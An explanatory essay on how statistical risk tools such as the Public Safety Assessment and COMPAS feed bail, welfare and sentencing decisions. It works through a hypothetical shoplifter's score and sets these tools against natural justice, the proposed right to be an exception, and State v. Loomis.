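# Individual exceptions and human override in automated welfare, bail and sentencing decisions

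## How recommendation tools work and what natural justice requires

In courts and welfare agencies, a recommender system, or recommendation tool, is software that scores a person and suggests to a judge or official whether to release or detain them, pay or refuse them, or divert or imprison them. It is different from the software that suggests films or products. The person being decided about is called the decision-subject.

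Most of these tools score a person using the records of other people. Developers take a large set of past cases, find which recorded facts were associated with a missed court date or a new arrest, and use those facts to score new people. The score describes how people with the same recorded facts behaved on average, so it will be wrong for some individuals. An exception is a person for whom a generally sound rule gives an unsuitable result. Common-law judges developed rules for how officials must treat individuals, called natural justice, centuries before anyone used a computer to score defendants.

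Agencies have a reasonable case for using the tools. A 1996 review of 136 studies found that statistical formulas predicted better on average than professionals relying on judgement alone, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an American programme that helps courts run the tools. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, finds that comparisons between the tools and judges are hard to make and give mixed results.

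### One bail case through the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most common bail tool in the United States. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states use it. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and the list in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* includes counties that adopted it in 2026. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created the tool in 2013 from 1.5 million cases. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, only about half were usable, because in the rest the court had detained the person or the data had gaps. Someone held in jail until trial cannot miss court, so the tool was built entirely on data about people whom judges had released.

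Suppose that police in New Orleans arrest a man of 22 for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. No court has ever sent him to prison. Before his first appearance, an intake specialist from the court's pretrial service scores him. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes this step for judges. The specialist needs only court records, not an interview. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate an official score by hand, but the points are public, and anyone can check the sum using the organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

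| Recorded factor | This defendant | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
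| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

Higher scores mean worse prospects. The PSA produces only these three results, and each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn them into a course of action, so the same scores can lead to different conditions in different places. The *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the man's 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest at Risk Level 4 out of 5, which means release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. A violence flag would have moved him up to Level 5, which is marked "Detention Hearing". In Calaveras County, California, the Superior Court and Probation Department's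 *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same scores at Level 2 out of 3, which means phone check-ins, court reminders and any conditions particular to the case.

The PSA's scores and the local table that matches them to levels of supervision together make a recommendation tool, because they give the judge a suggestion about a named person, whatever the label. The tool's supporters dislike the word "recommendation". Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* says that the PSA gives a score and makes no recommendation to release or detain, and that the local table should never include detention. The same organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the levels "presumptive", meaning a starting point where the judge knows nothing further. New Orleans has nonetheless headed its table "Release & Supervision Recommendations" and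 put a detention hearing at the top of it.

Suppose the man missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. The points table has no entry for why a hearing was missed. Without the missed hearing, his totals would fall to 2 and 6, and his scaled scores to 3 and 4. New Orleans would then place him at Level 3, with standard supervision, and Calaveras at Level 1, with no check-ins. His age also matters. If he were 23, he would lose two points, which would be enough for Level 1 in Calaveras but would change nothing in New Orleans.

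The judge may take the hospital stay into account. The New Orleans bench card leaves the decision to judges, based on the circumstances of the case, their knowledge of the law and their discretion. The developers' guide lists other things for a judge to weigh, including what the lawyers and any victims say and the person's work, housing and family life. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research also advises jurisdictions to limit the types of situation in which judges depart from the table, because otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule".

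That advice responds to a real difficulty. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information that the tool lacks and *ε* is noise, such as the effect of a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. The hospital letter belongs to *U* and a sullen expression probably belongs to *ε*. The judge sees both in the same few minutes, so a procedure that lets in the relevant information will tend to let in the noise as well.

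### How well the scores predict

Most deployed tools are simple weighted sums like the one in the table above. The PSA's developers appear to have estimated its weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded them to whole numbers. The company behind COMPAS, another American tool, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar additive structure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real application of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This may be because a short list of facts such as age and past convictions contains few complex patterns for a more advanced method to find.

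Researchers usually measure these tools by the AUC ("area under the curve"). If we pick at random one released person who was later re-arrested and one who was not, the AUC is the probability that the re-arrested person had the higher score, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool in that range ranks 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. By the field's benchmarks, an AUC of 0.64 is "good" and 0.71 is "excellent".

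Later evidence shows how much a tool's accuracy depends on where it is used. In 2025 Zottola and colleagues reported on 4,570 cases from Pennington County in which the court had released the person on a promise to return. The PSA's re-arrest score predicted fairly well there, but its missed-court score predicted poorly. For Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the cases, the missed-court score was roughly reversed, with 43% of those with the lowest risk score coming to all their hearings, against 60% of those with the highest. The researchers advised the county not to set release conditions by that score. The dozen earlier validations they list from other places had all found at least fair prediction overall, so Pennington County is an outlier, which a defendant there could not have known from the national figures.

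AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank everybody correctly and still overstate every risk. Calibration rules this out, because it requires that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk do the thing predicted. Few validation studies report calibration.

Good calibration does not protect individuals from error either. The Calaveras table gives a success rate for each score, and for a new-arrest score of 5, which the shoplifter has, the rate is 55%. If that figure is exactly right and a court treats everyone with a 5 as a future arrestee, 55 in every hundred will be false positives, people flagged as a risk who would not have been arrested again, without any fault in the tool. Even at the top score of 6, half of the people in the Pennington County study were not arrested. A court can reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which it treats people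 as dangerous, but it will then miss more of those who do go on to offend. Where to set the threshold is a question of values that statistics cannot settle. The score also cannot identify the 55, because all hundred people have the same score, so telling them apart would require further facts about each person.

### Software that calculates and predicts nothing

Much welfare software is of a different kind. Programmers write the conditions of a statute as explicit steps, and the program applies them to the claimant's data. Imagine a benefit of 400 a month that falls by 50 for every 100 of earnings. A claimant who earned 300 receives 250. The program has compared that claimant with nobody and forecast nothing, so AUC, calibration and false positives do not apply to it. (Some agencies also run predictive tools, for instance to choose which claims to check for fraud, and those share the limits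 of bail scores.)

A rule-based program can still produce a wrong result for an individual if the programmer misread the statute or the earnings record is false. A harder case to resolve is a harsh result that follows from correct law and accurate data because the drafters never considered someone in the claimant's position. A bail judge who disagrees with a score can decide otherwise, but a benefits official needs a legal power to pay a sum different from the one correctly calculated, and the statute may not provide it.

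### The two rules of natural justice

Natural justice, or procedural fairness, is the common-law duty to decide by a fair procedure. It governs how an official reaches a decision, not the merits of that decision. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (2026), an English judge repeated that public law is not normally concerned with the substance of public decisions.

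The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Procedural Fairness* divides the duty into two requirements. Under the fair hearing rule, a person must know the case against them and have a real chance to answer it before a decision harms them. The rule against bias requires a decision-maker who has no stake in the result and who does not appear, to an informed observer, to have prejudged it. Both rules apply when officials detain people and when they decide on pensions or other support. Legislatures can limit the duty, but Australian courts require them to do so in plain words.

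The foundational English case dates from 1615. The town of Plymouth had removed James Bagg, a burgess, from office for insulting a succession of mayors. Chief Justice Coke held the removal void, partly because nobody had heard Bagg's answer first. Craig, in *Natural Justice in English Law*, finds in the judgment two justifications for a hearing that lawyers still give today: it makes a correct result more likely, and it respects the person's dignity whatever the result. If a software score predicted better than any hearing could, the first justification would weaken but the second would be unaffected.

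Craig notes that in both English common law and American constitutional law, the right to a hearing applies to decisions about particular people and not to the making of general rules. A defendant can therefore ask for a hearing on his own release, but he has no right to one on where officials set the cutoffs in the tool's table.

The leading English statement of what fairness requires is in the House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993). Four men serving mandatory life sentences for murder could deduce the minimum terms that the Home Secretary had fixed for them, which ranged from 11 to 20 years, but could not find out why he had chosen them. The Lords held that he had to give them reasons and confirmed, as the Law Gazette noted, their right to make written representations about the term. *Principle of natural justice*, published by the Hong Kong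 legal information service CLIC, sets out Lord Mustill's general principles. What fairness requires depends on context, and the standards may change over time. Fairness will "very often" require that the person can make representations, before or after the decision, and that they learn the gist of the case against them, since they cannot usefully answer it otherwise.

Canada's Supreme Court made the link with the stakes explicit. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican domestic worker with four Canadian-born children and a psychiatric illness, faced deportation after eleven years in the country. She asked for an exemption, on humanitarian grounds, from the rule that people must apply for residence from abroad. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the judges listed five factors that settle how much procedure an official owes:

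- how closely the process resembles a court's
- the terms of the statute, including whether it allows an appeal
- the importance of the decision to the person
- any procedure or result that the person had legitimate grounds to expect
- the agency's own choice of procedure

Natural justice requires stricter procedural protection when a decision has a greater effect on someone's life. In *Baker v Canada*, Baker was entitled to reasons and to full and fair consideration of her evidence, but a written application without an interview was enough.

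Two details of the case bear on recommendation tools. First, Baker was asking for an exception, which the Court treated as a reason for a more relaxed procedure and weighed against what she stood to lose. Second, a junior officer had summarised her file and recommended refusal, a job now often done by a recommendation tool, and a senior officer had then made the decision. The junior officer's notes dwelt on her children, her illness and her likely cost to the welfare system. The trial judge thought the notes unimportant because the decision-maker had not written them. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that the duty of impartiality covers every officer who plays a role in the decision and that these notes gave a reasonable appearance of bias.

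The nearest American equivalent of natural justice is due process, which the constitution guarantees to anyone whom government would deprive of life, liberty or property. Detention deprives a person of liberty. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court treated welfare payments as a protected interest that a state may not cut off without first hearing the recipient. Because the guarantee is constitutional, a legislature cannot remove it by statute, however clear the wording. What it requires still varies. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) the court accepted that the cost of an additional safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* discusses this passage alongside an English dispute over a motorway. In that case, Lord Diplock accepted that objectors needed enough information to challenge the accuracy of the government's case,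 which rested partly on statistical models of traffic.

### Where a person's circumstances can enter

The shoplifter's hospital stay could affect his case at five points.

1. Inputs. Staff can correct a false record, and designers could add a field for the reason behind a missed hearing. The PSA has no such field.
2. Recommendation. Pretrial staff can suggest a level that does not match the score. American professional standards, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reproduce, call for a clear policy on how they may do it. A tool could also abstain, which means giving no recommendation and passing the case to a person.
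3. Hearing. The man or his lawyer can produce the hospital letter, provided they know that the missed date counted against him. PSA reports must list the result for each factor, so in principle they can know.
4. Final decision. The judge can override the recommendation, and the tools have so far had at most modest effects on what judges decide. An official who applied a table so rigidly that no letter could change the result would be fettering their discretion, which the common law forbids.
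5. Review. A higher court or a second official can look at the case again, by which time the man may already have spent weeks under supervision or in jail.

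## The right to be an exception to a statistical rule

The shoplifter who missed court because he was in hospital can argue that the Public Safety Assessment's rule does not fit him without challenging the whole tool. He can accept that people who miss one hearing are more likely to miss another. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a legal right based on this kind of argument. They start from the premise that every rule drawn from data fails for some people, through no fault of their own, and that nobody can list those people in advance. An official who could list them would already know the right decisions and would not need the tool.

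Under the proposed right, a court or agency may not presume that a tool suits the person in front of it, however accurate the tool is on average. It may harm someone on the strength of a recommendation only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. Cen and Raghavan break this down into three tests:

- Harm: how badly could the decision hurt this person?
- Individualisation: does the tool consider enough of the relevant facts about them?
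- Uncertainty: is the remaining doubt small enough to justify that harm?

A decision with trivial consequences needs only a cursory look, while a decision to imprison someone needs a great deal more.

The right's effect depends on how strictly one reads it. Under an earlier draft, *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen 2022), the decision-maker should "consider the possibility" that someone is an exception. A judge could do that briefly and then follow the score. Under the joint paper, when the risk of harm is high, the judge should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only with enough confidence that the presumption is wrong. Since half of the people with the PSA's top score in Pennington County had no new arrest, a judge who took the presumption literally could hardly ever detain anyone on the score alone.

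Cen and Raghavan trace the idea to human dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person, and to American death-penalty rulings such as *Woodson* and *Lockett*, which required courts to consider the individual offender. They do not base the right on dignity alone, because lawyers have used that concept to support conflicting claims.

### How exceptions arise

Cen and Raghavan give four causes of exceptions, and most of them do not involve groups that the training data left out. Developers therefore may not be able to predict who the exceptions will be.

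Because of sampling bias, some kinds of case appear too rarely in the data for a tool to learn from them. If a medical condition occurs once in a large data set, a method that minimises average error can get that patient wrong with almost no effect on the average. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has a gap of this sort, because its data include few of the kinds of defendant whom judges habitually detained.

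A model may also have too little capacity, meaning it is too simple for the pattern it has to capture. A straight line drawn through a curve will be close in some stretches and far off in others. The PSA adds up points, and one recent missed hearing adds the same two points to everyone's missed-court score. If a missed hearing strongly predicted another for a man of 40 but only weakly for a man of 19, such a sum could not represent the difference.

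Distribution shift occurs when the patterns in the training data do not hold where officials use the tool. Cen and Raghavan would not expect a tool trained on American criminal cases to perform well in Britain. Patterns can also differ over much shorter distances. In Pennington County, Native American defendants with higher missed-court scores on the PSA tended to miss court less often. This looks like distribution shift, although there may be other explanations.

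The last cause is partial observability, which means that a relevant fact is not among the tool's inputs. The model cannot tell two types of people apart, so it treats the rarer type like the more common one. For example, a computer science department that looked only at applicants' grades and undergraduate subject would turn away good candidates who had studied something else and then worked in the field. The shoplifter's hospital stay is another example. A hearing can best address this cause because a letter can supply the missing fact, whereas a defendant would be unlikely to demonstrate sampling bias in the ten minutes before a bail decision.

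### What more data can reduce

All four causes have remedies in principle: more cases, a richer model, local data, another question on the form. Much of machine learning rests on the belief that enough information will eliminate the errors. Cen and Raghavan think this is only partly right, because information reduces only one of two kinds of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature that uses only past years' records will improve if the forecaster adds today's reading. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the forecaster has all the information that exists at the time, because the outcome depends on things that have not happened yet, such as overnight changes in the wind.

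Suppose that police will re-arrest 20% of defendants with a certain record before trial. A tool that estimates this rate *p* from *n* past defendants will typically be off by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With four past defendants that is 20 percentage points, with 100 it is four points, and with 10,000 it is less than half a point. This error is epistemic, and enough data can make it as small as we like. But even when the tool has the rate exactly right, the next defendant still has a one in five chance of re-arrest. Another million records would not show whether he will be re-arrested, which may depend on whether he finds work next month or whom he happens to meet.

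Adding facts about a person can even make epistemic uncertainty worse. Cen and Raghavan imagine a medical tool that compares each patient with similar past patients. If the designer adds the patient's height and weight in every year of life, hardly any past patient will be similar. Even ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible combinations, so 1,000 past cases average less than one per combination. A designer can avoid this by assuming that each fact adds its own fixed amount to the risk, as the PSA does, but that brings back the problem of a model too simple for the pattern.

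Cen and Raghavan seem to misclassify some uncertainty as aleatoric. They point out that a college never sees how rejected applicants would have done. But the college could reduce that uncertainty by admitting a few applicants at random, which would make it epistemic. Their other reason for calling uncertainty aleatoric is more persuasive. A student can do better than earlier students with the same record, and a college that relies on a prediction holds each new applicant responsible for the performance of strangers. Their extreme case is a court deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will one day commit murder. Even if the prediction used every fact available at birth, almost nobody would think it enough to justify confinement.

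### Counting the wrongly flagged among 1,000 defendants

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court and, if it released them all, police would re-arrest 200 before trial, a base rate of 20%. A tool flags half of those 200 as high-risk, and also flags 20% of the other 800. These rates are invented, but a tool with an AUC of about 0.7, which is normal for bail, could produce them.

| | New arrest if released | No new arrest | Total |
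|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 640 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool has flagged 260 people and is wrong about 160 of them, or 62%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it sorts correctly, is 74%, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would score 80%. The tool still beats chance, since a coin toss would flag about 500 people and be wrong about 400 of them.

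Suppose the judge now hears from the defendants, and 40 of the 260 can document a good reason for an earlier missed hearing. Police would re-arrest only four of those 40. If the judge releases all 40, the number of people detained needlessly falls from 160 to 124. That is a real benefit, though it leads to four more arrests. But 124 of the 220 people still in detention (56%) would also have avoided re-arrest, and they have no such documents to show the judge.

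The court could also raise the threshold. If the tool flagged only 20% of future arrestees and 5% of the others, it would flag 40 people correctly and 40 wrongly, and it would miss 160 future arrestees, up from 100.

At the same error rates, a larger share of a tool's flags will be wrong when the outcome it predicts is rarer. Violence, the outcome that courts most want to prevent, is rare. If the tool predicted violent arrests with the original error rates and a base rate of 5%, it would correctly flag 25 of the 50 people who would be arrested for violence and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so 88% of its flags would be wrong.

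### A breach without a provable mistake

No real court could fill in that table. If it detains all 260 people, it never learns which of them would have stayed out of trouble, and none of them can prove that they would have. A right that protected people only against proven mistakes would be useless to a detained defendant. For Cen and Raghavan, whether a decision breaches the right therefore depends on how the decision-maker used the tool, whether or not the prediction was correct.

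They illustrate this with a rule that flips a coin for each recommendation. In a group like the one above, the coin would flag about 100 people correctly and 400 wrongly. All of them would have the same complaint, because a coin flip is not a fit basis for locking anyone up. Conversely, a tool can make a mistake about someone without breaching the right if the decision-maker gave the three tests the attention that the stakes called for. Nor does the right let people cancel a decision merely by declaring themselves exceptions.

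Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in three steps. It would first assess the harm the decision could do. It would then show how individualised the tool is, for instance by listing its inputs or reporting finer measures than overall accuracy, such as calibration. Finally, it would show that uncertainty actually affects the decision. Software that decides alone must take the uncertainty into account, while a tool that informs a judge must communicate it in a form the judge can use. Calaveras County would do fairly well on this last step, since its table gives a success rate for each score, but less well on individualisation, because the PSA's inputs don't include the reason for a missed hearing.

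Afterwards, a person could challenge the decision. Cen and Raghavan take their template from the American law on disparate impact, which lets workers sue over an employment practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex. The employer can answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the employer's need with less harm. A challenge under the proposed right would go through similar stages:

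1. The shoplifter shows that the justification fails on harm, individualisation or uncertainty. He could argue that the tool counts missed hearings and ignores the reasons for them.
2. The court or agency answers that a better procedure would demand significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others. It could say that checking reasons would mean interviewing every defendant, when the PSA's great advantage is that it needs only court records.
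3. The shoplifter offers an alternative that avoids this cost, such as a box that a defence lawyer can tick, with proof attached, before staff calculate the score.

Cen and Raghavan also want to move the burden of proof from the individual to the agency. They criticise the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* for treating a sentencing tool's general accuracy as proof that it was suitable for Loomis. Yet their procedure requires the individual to prove the first stage. If agencies had to disclose the written justification, this would be easier, because a lawyer could attack a missing or weak one. Litigation of this kind can also take years, while a shoplifting case may be over in weeks, so the procedure looks better suited to making a county change its tool than to getting an individual defendant out of jail.

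### Whether human judgment is more individual

The proposal assumes that each case deserves judgment on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means assessing a case without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. A statistical tool gives the same score to everyone with the same inputs, and adding inputs only makes these groups smaller. A person can notice a fact that the tool's designers didn't anticipate and consider whether it matters.

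According to a review of *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, he considers generalisation unavoidable because nobody has time for in-depth inquiry before every decision. He defends, on practical grounds, generalisations that are true only relatively speaking, such as that teenagers drive worse than most people. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports his comparison with car insurance, where most people accept actuarial pricing as a fact of life. A more recent philosophical work, *Differences that Make a Difference*, likewise holds that statistical profiling is a universal feature of human thinking and not wrongful in itself. On this view, a practice is wrongful if it places unreasonable burdens on people.

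Schauer's argument also applies to the hospital letter. A judge who accepts the letter assumes that such letters are usually genuine, that patients usually cannot get to court, and that people who miss a hearing for this reason usually attend the next one. These are all generalisations about other people and, unlike the PSA's weights, they have not been tested.

This seems to rule out individual justice in the strict sense, but a smaller difference remains. The judge can bring in a new generalisation when an unexpected fact requires one, which the PSA cannot do. In 2022 Cen and Raghavan wrote that most data-driven rules, if not all, had fixed inputs. That remains true of the points-based tools that courts use. But language models can now read a letter and respond to facts that nobody listed in advance, so fixed inputs are a limitation of these tools and not of software in general.

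The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a less demanding definition of treating someone as an individual. It requires using "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical" that is reasonably available (quoted in Huq, *A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020). On this definition, the judge must read the hospital letter and consider the score, if it is valid, because ignoring relevant statistics would fail to treat the defendant as an individual. A tool that ignores the letter fails to do so because it leaves out relevant information, but the definition doesn't require anybody to give up generalising.

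Other philosophers think more than information is at stake. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025) adopts Benjamin Eidelson's view that treating people as individuals means respecting them as people who make their own choices. On this view, officials should give weight to a person's past choices and recognize that the person may choose differently in future. Eidelson allows uses of statistics that meet these conditions. Sabera goes further and rejects predictions altogether as a basis for punishment or policing, accepting preventive detention only in rare, serious cases where the person's own conduct is highly suspicious.

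Sabera argues against Renée Jorgensen, who holds that predictions in criminal justice can be fair to the people they burden. Jorgensen's conditions, as Sabera reports them, are that the predictive facts are within the person's control, that the public can understand and criticise them, and that any extra burden brings the person a benefit that outweighs it. The PSA would probably not meet the first condition. The shoplifter cannot help being 22, which adds two points to his score. Defendants can normally control whether they attend court, but he could not on the day he was in hospital. Sabera objects that many predictive facts similarly look like choices but partly reflect circumstances, as when someone from a heavily policed area has friends with arrest records.

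The kind of question the court is answering also matters. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) imagines a concert at which 99% of the audience got in without buying a ticket. You bought one, but the state prosecutes you because, statistically, you probably did not. Your choice to obey the law has made no difference to what happens to you, and others will see little point in obeying it. Huq accepts this reasoning when the question is about past conduct. Evidence about the crowd would be the same whether or not you had paid, whereas a witness who watched you at the ticket desk would probably have reported something different if you had not.

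Huq does not think the objection applies to predictions, including those made in bail decisions. Governments already impose seat-belt and vaccination rules because of evidence about whole populations, so he asks why such evidence should be inadequate for bail or parole. The comparison is not very convincing, because a seat-belt rule places a small burden on everybody, while detention places a very heavy one on a few people, most of whom, in the example above, would have done nothing. But the distinction between judging past acts and predicting future ones is useful. A welfare agency that accuses someone of past fraud because of a risk score is in the same position as the concert prosecutor. A sentencing judge has to consider both the past and the future, since a sentence punishes a past act and may also aim to prevent another.

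### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, responds to the growing idea, most prominent in European data protection law, that people should have a right to a human decision. He considers several justifications and finds none strong enough to support a general right.

The first is accuracy. American courts promise people a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. Huq thinks that machines will often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do, though comparisons with judges have had mixed results, which makes this less certain than it appeared in 2020. He also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part for its own sake, or that human decisions are better reasoned. Officials often give no reasons, while the designers of a tool have at least had to choose its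 aims, inputs and data deliberately.

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. He calls a tool well-calibrated if its training data are sound and it performs as well as the industry normally expects, which differs from the statistical meaning of calibration. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. This right is attractive because a court could order an agency to repair a bad tool, which would help everyone the tool scores. A right to a human decision helps only people who know about it and use it, and the human may make more mistakes than the tool.

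The weakness of this suggestion is that a good tool still fails some people. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person looked into it. A tool could meet every industry standard and still wrongly flag her, because such standards mostly concern performance across many cases. Cen and Raghavan want to fill this gap. A legal system could adopt both rights, one to improve the tool and the other to protect the people the improved tool still gets wrong.

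Huq also limits his argument by holding that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. Some requests for an exception are purely factual, such as the claim that the shoplifter is more likely to attend court than his score suggests. In others, someone whom the rule describes correctly asks for leniency. For example, a claimant who did miss a deadline may ask the agency to pay anyway because she was caring for a dying parent. A better prediction would not help her, and by Huq's test a person should decide cases like hers.

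Human deciders also disagree with one another, and Binns acknowledges that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequities. Suppose two judges each hear 20 of the 40 defendants with documented reasons, and each group includes two people who would be arrested if released. One judge accepts every letter and the other accepts none. Needless detentions fall from 160 to 142, so the court does better than it would by following the tool. But 20 people go home while 20 others with equally good excuses go to jail because they had a different judge. American legislatures adopted mandatory minimum sentences partly to prevent such disparities. Cen and Raghavan note that this moved discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charges and explain their decisions much less than judges do.

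Cen and Raghavan see some value in human inconsistency. If every employer uses the same hiring software, an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected everywhere, whereas human employers make different mistakes and one of them may offer a job. Repeated errors can also reinforce themselves. If several welfare agencies use a tool that wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters, those people never receive payments, and later versions of the tool learn only from the records of people who did. This argument works well for jobs, where a person can apply many times, but less well for a defendant, who usually gets one judge and cannot choose another.

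### How much harm, and how much certainty

The proposal is least developed on how to measure harm, which is where a judge would most need guidance. Cen and Raghavan leave this outside the scope of their paper and refer readers to European law, where the tests are whether a decision has "significant effects" or belongs to a high-risk category. Those tests classify types of decision, so they can establish that bail matters more than a parking permit, but not that one defendant would lose his job after three weeks in jail while another would lose very little. A right designed around individual differences would presumably require measuring harm individually as well.

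The proposal also does not specify whose harm counts. Cen and Raghavan tell an uncertain decision-maker to err on the side of less harm, by which they seem to mean harm to the decision-subject. Releasing all 260 flagged defendants would spare 160 people needless detention but lead to 100 more arrests, some for offences with victims. The proposal lets an agency raise harm to others as a defence against a challenge, and Cen's draft lets a decision-maker consider it from the start, but neither specifies how much weight it should have.

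"Sufficient" certainty has no definite meaning without such weights. One standard way to define it is to let *c* be the harm of detaining someone who would not have been re-arrested, and *b* the benefit of detaining someone who would have been. Detention then does more good than harm on average only if the probability of re-arrest is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). This threshold is 50% if *b* and *c* are equal, and 91% if *c* is ten times *b*. The flagged group in the example has a 38% probability of re-arrest, so detaining them does more good than harm only if preventing one arrest matters more than avoiding 1.6 needless detentions.

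Cen and Raghavan might not accept this formula, because it trades one person's liberty against other people's safety, and rights normally exist to limit such trades. But a judge who has to decide quickly needs some threshold, and the right to be an exception doesn't set one, so two judges who chose 50% and 91% could both say they had respected it.

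## The right to a fair hearing when a score counts against someone

A person whose score does not fit their circumstances will usually have to rely on the right to a fair hearing, which is law, because the right to be an exception is still a proposal. When a score is part of the case against someone, a fair hearing has four steps, and each can fail differently.

1. Notice. The agency tells the person that it used a tool and what the result was. Illinois once sent a notice of cuts to home nursing whose only explanation was that they were "based on the individual assessment and the medical documents provided", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Nobody could tell from that what had changed.
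2. Disclosure. The person sees which facts went into the score and how the tool turned them into a result. The developer may refuse because the method is a trade secret, or the agency may hand over a formula that the person cannot use.
3. Answer. The person can correct the facts, add missing ones or argue that the tool suits them badly. This fails if they cannot get help, if the hearing officer has no power to change the result, or if the agency demands unrealistic proof, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it asked people to show what they had earned years before.
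4. Reasons. The decision-maker explains the result and deals with the answer. Telling the shoplifter that he is "high risk" only repeats the score. He needs to know why his hospital letter made no difference.

Disclosure is fairly easy with the Public Safety Assessment because its points are published, so the shoplifter's lawyer can show how much the missed hearing counted against the client. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the best-known American case on sentencing scores, could not show how much each factor counted against him.

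### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them.

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the corrections department gave the sentencing judge a report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales: pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation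 because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis compared his position to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found that a judge had denied due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not seen. His expert witness testified that a judge could not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

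The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the scores, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

A 2007 study for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, found the tool reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. The judges said they could not evaluate the research but allowed the tool anyway. Cen and Raghavan's complaint that the court relied on the tool's general accuracy is therefore not quite right, and what the court did seems worse.

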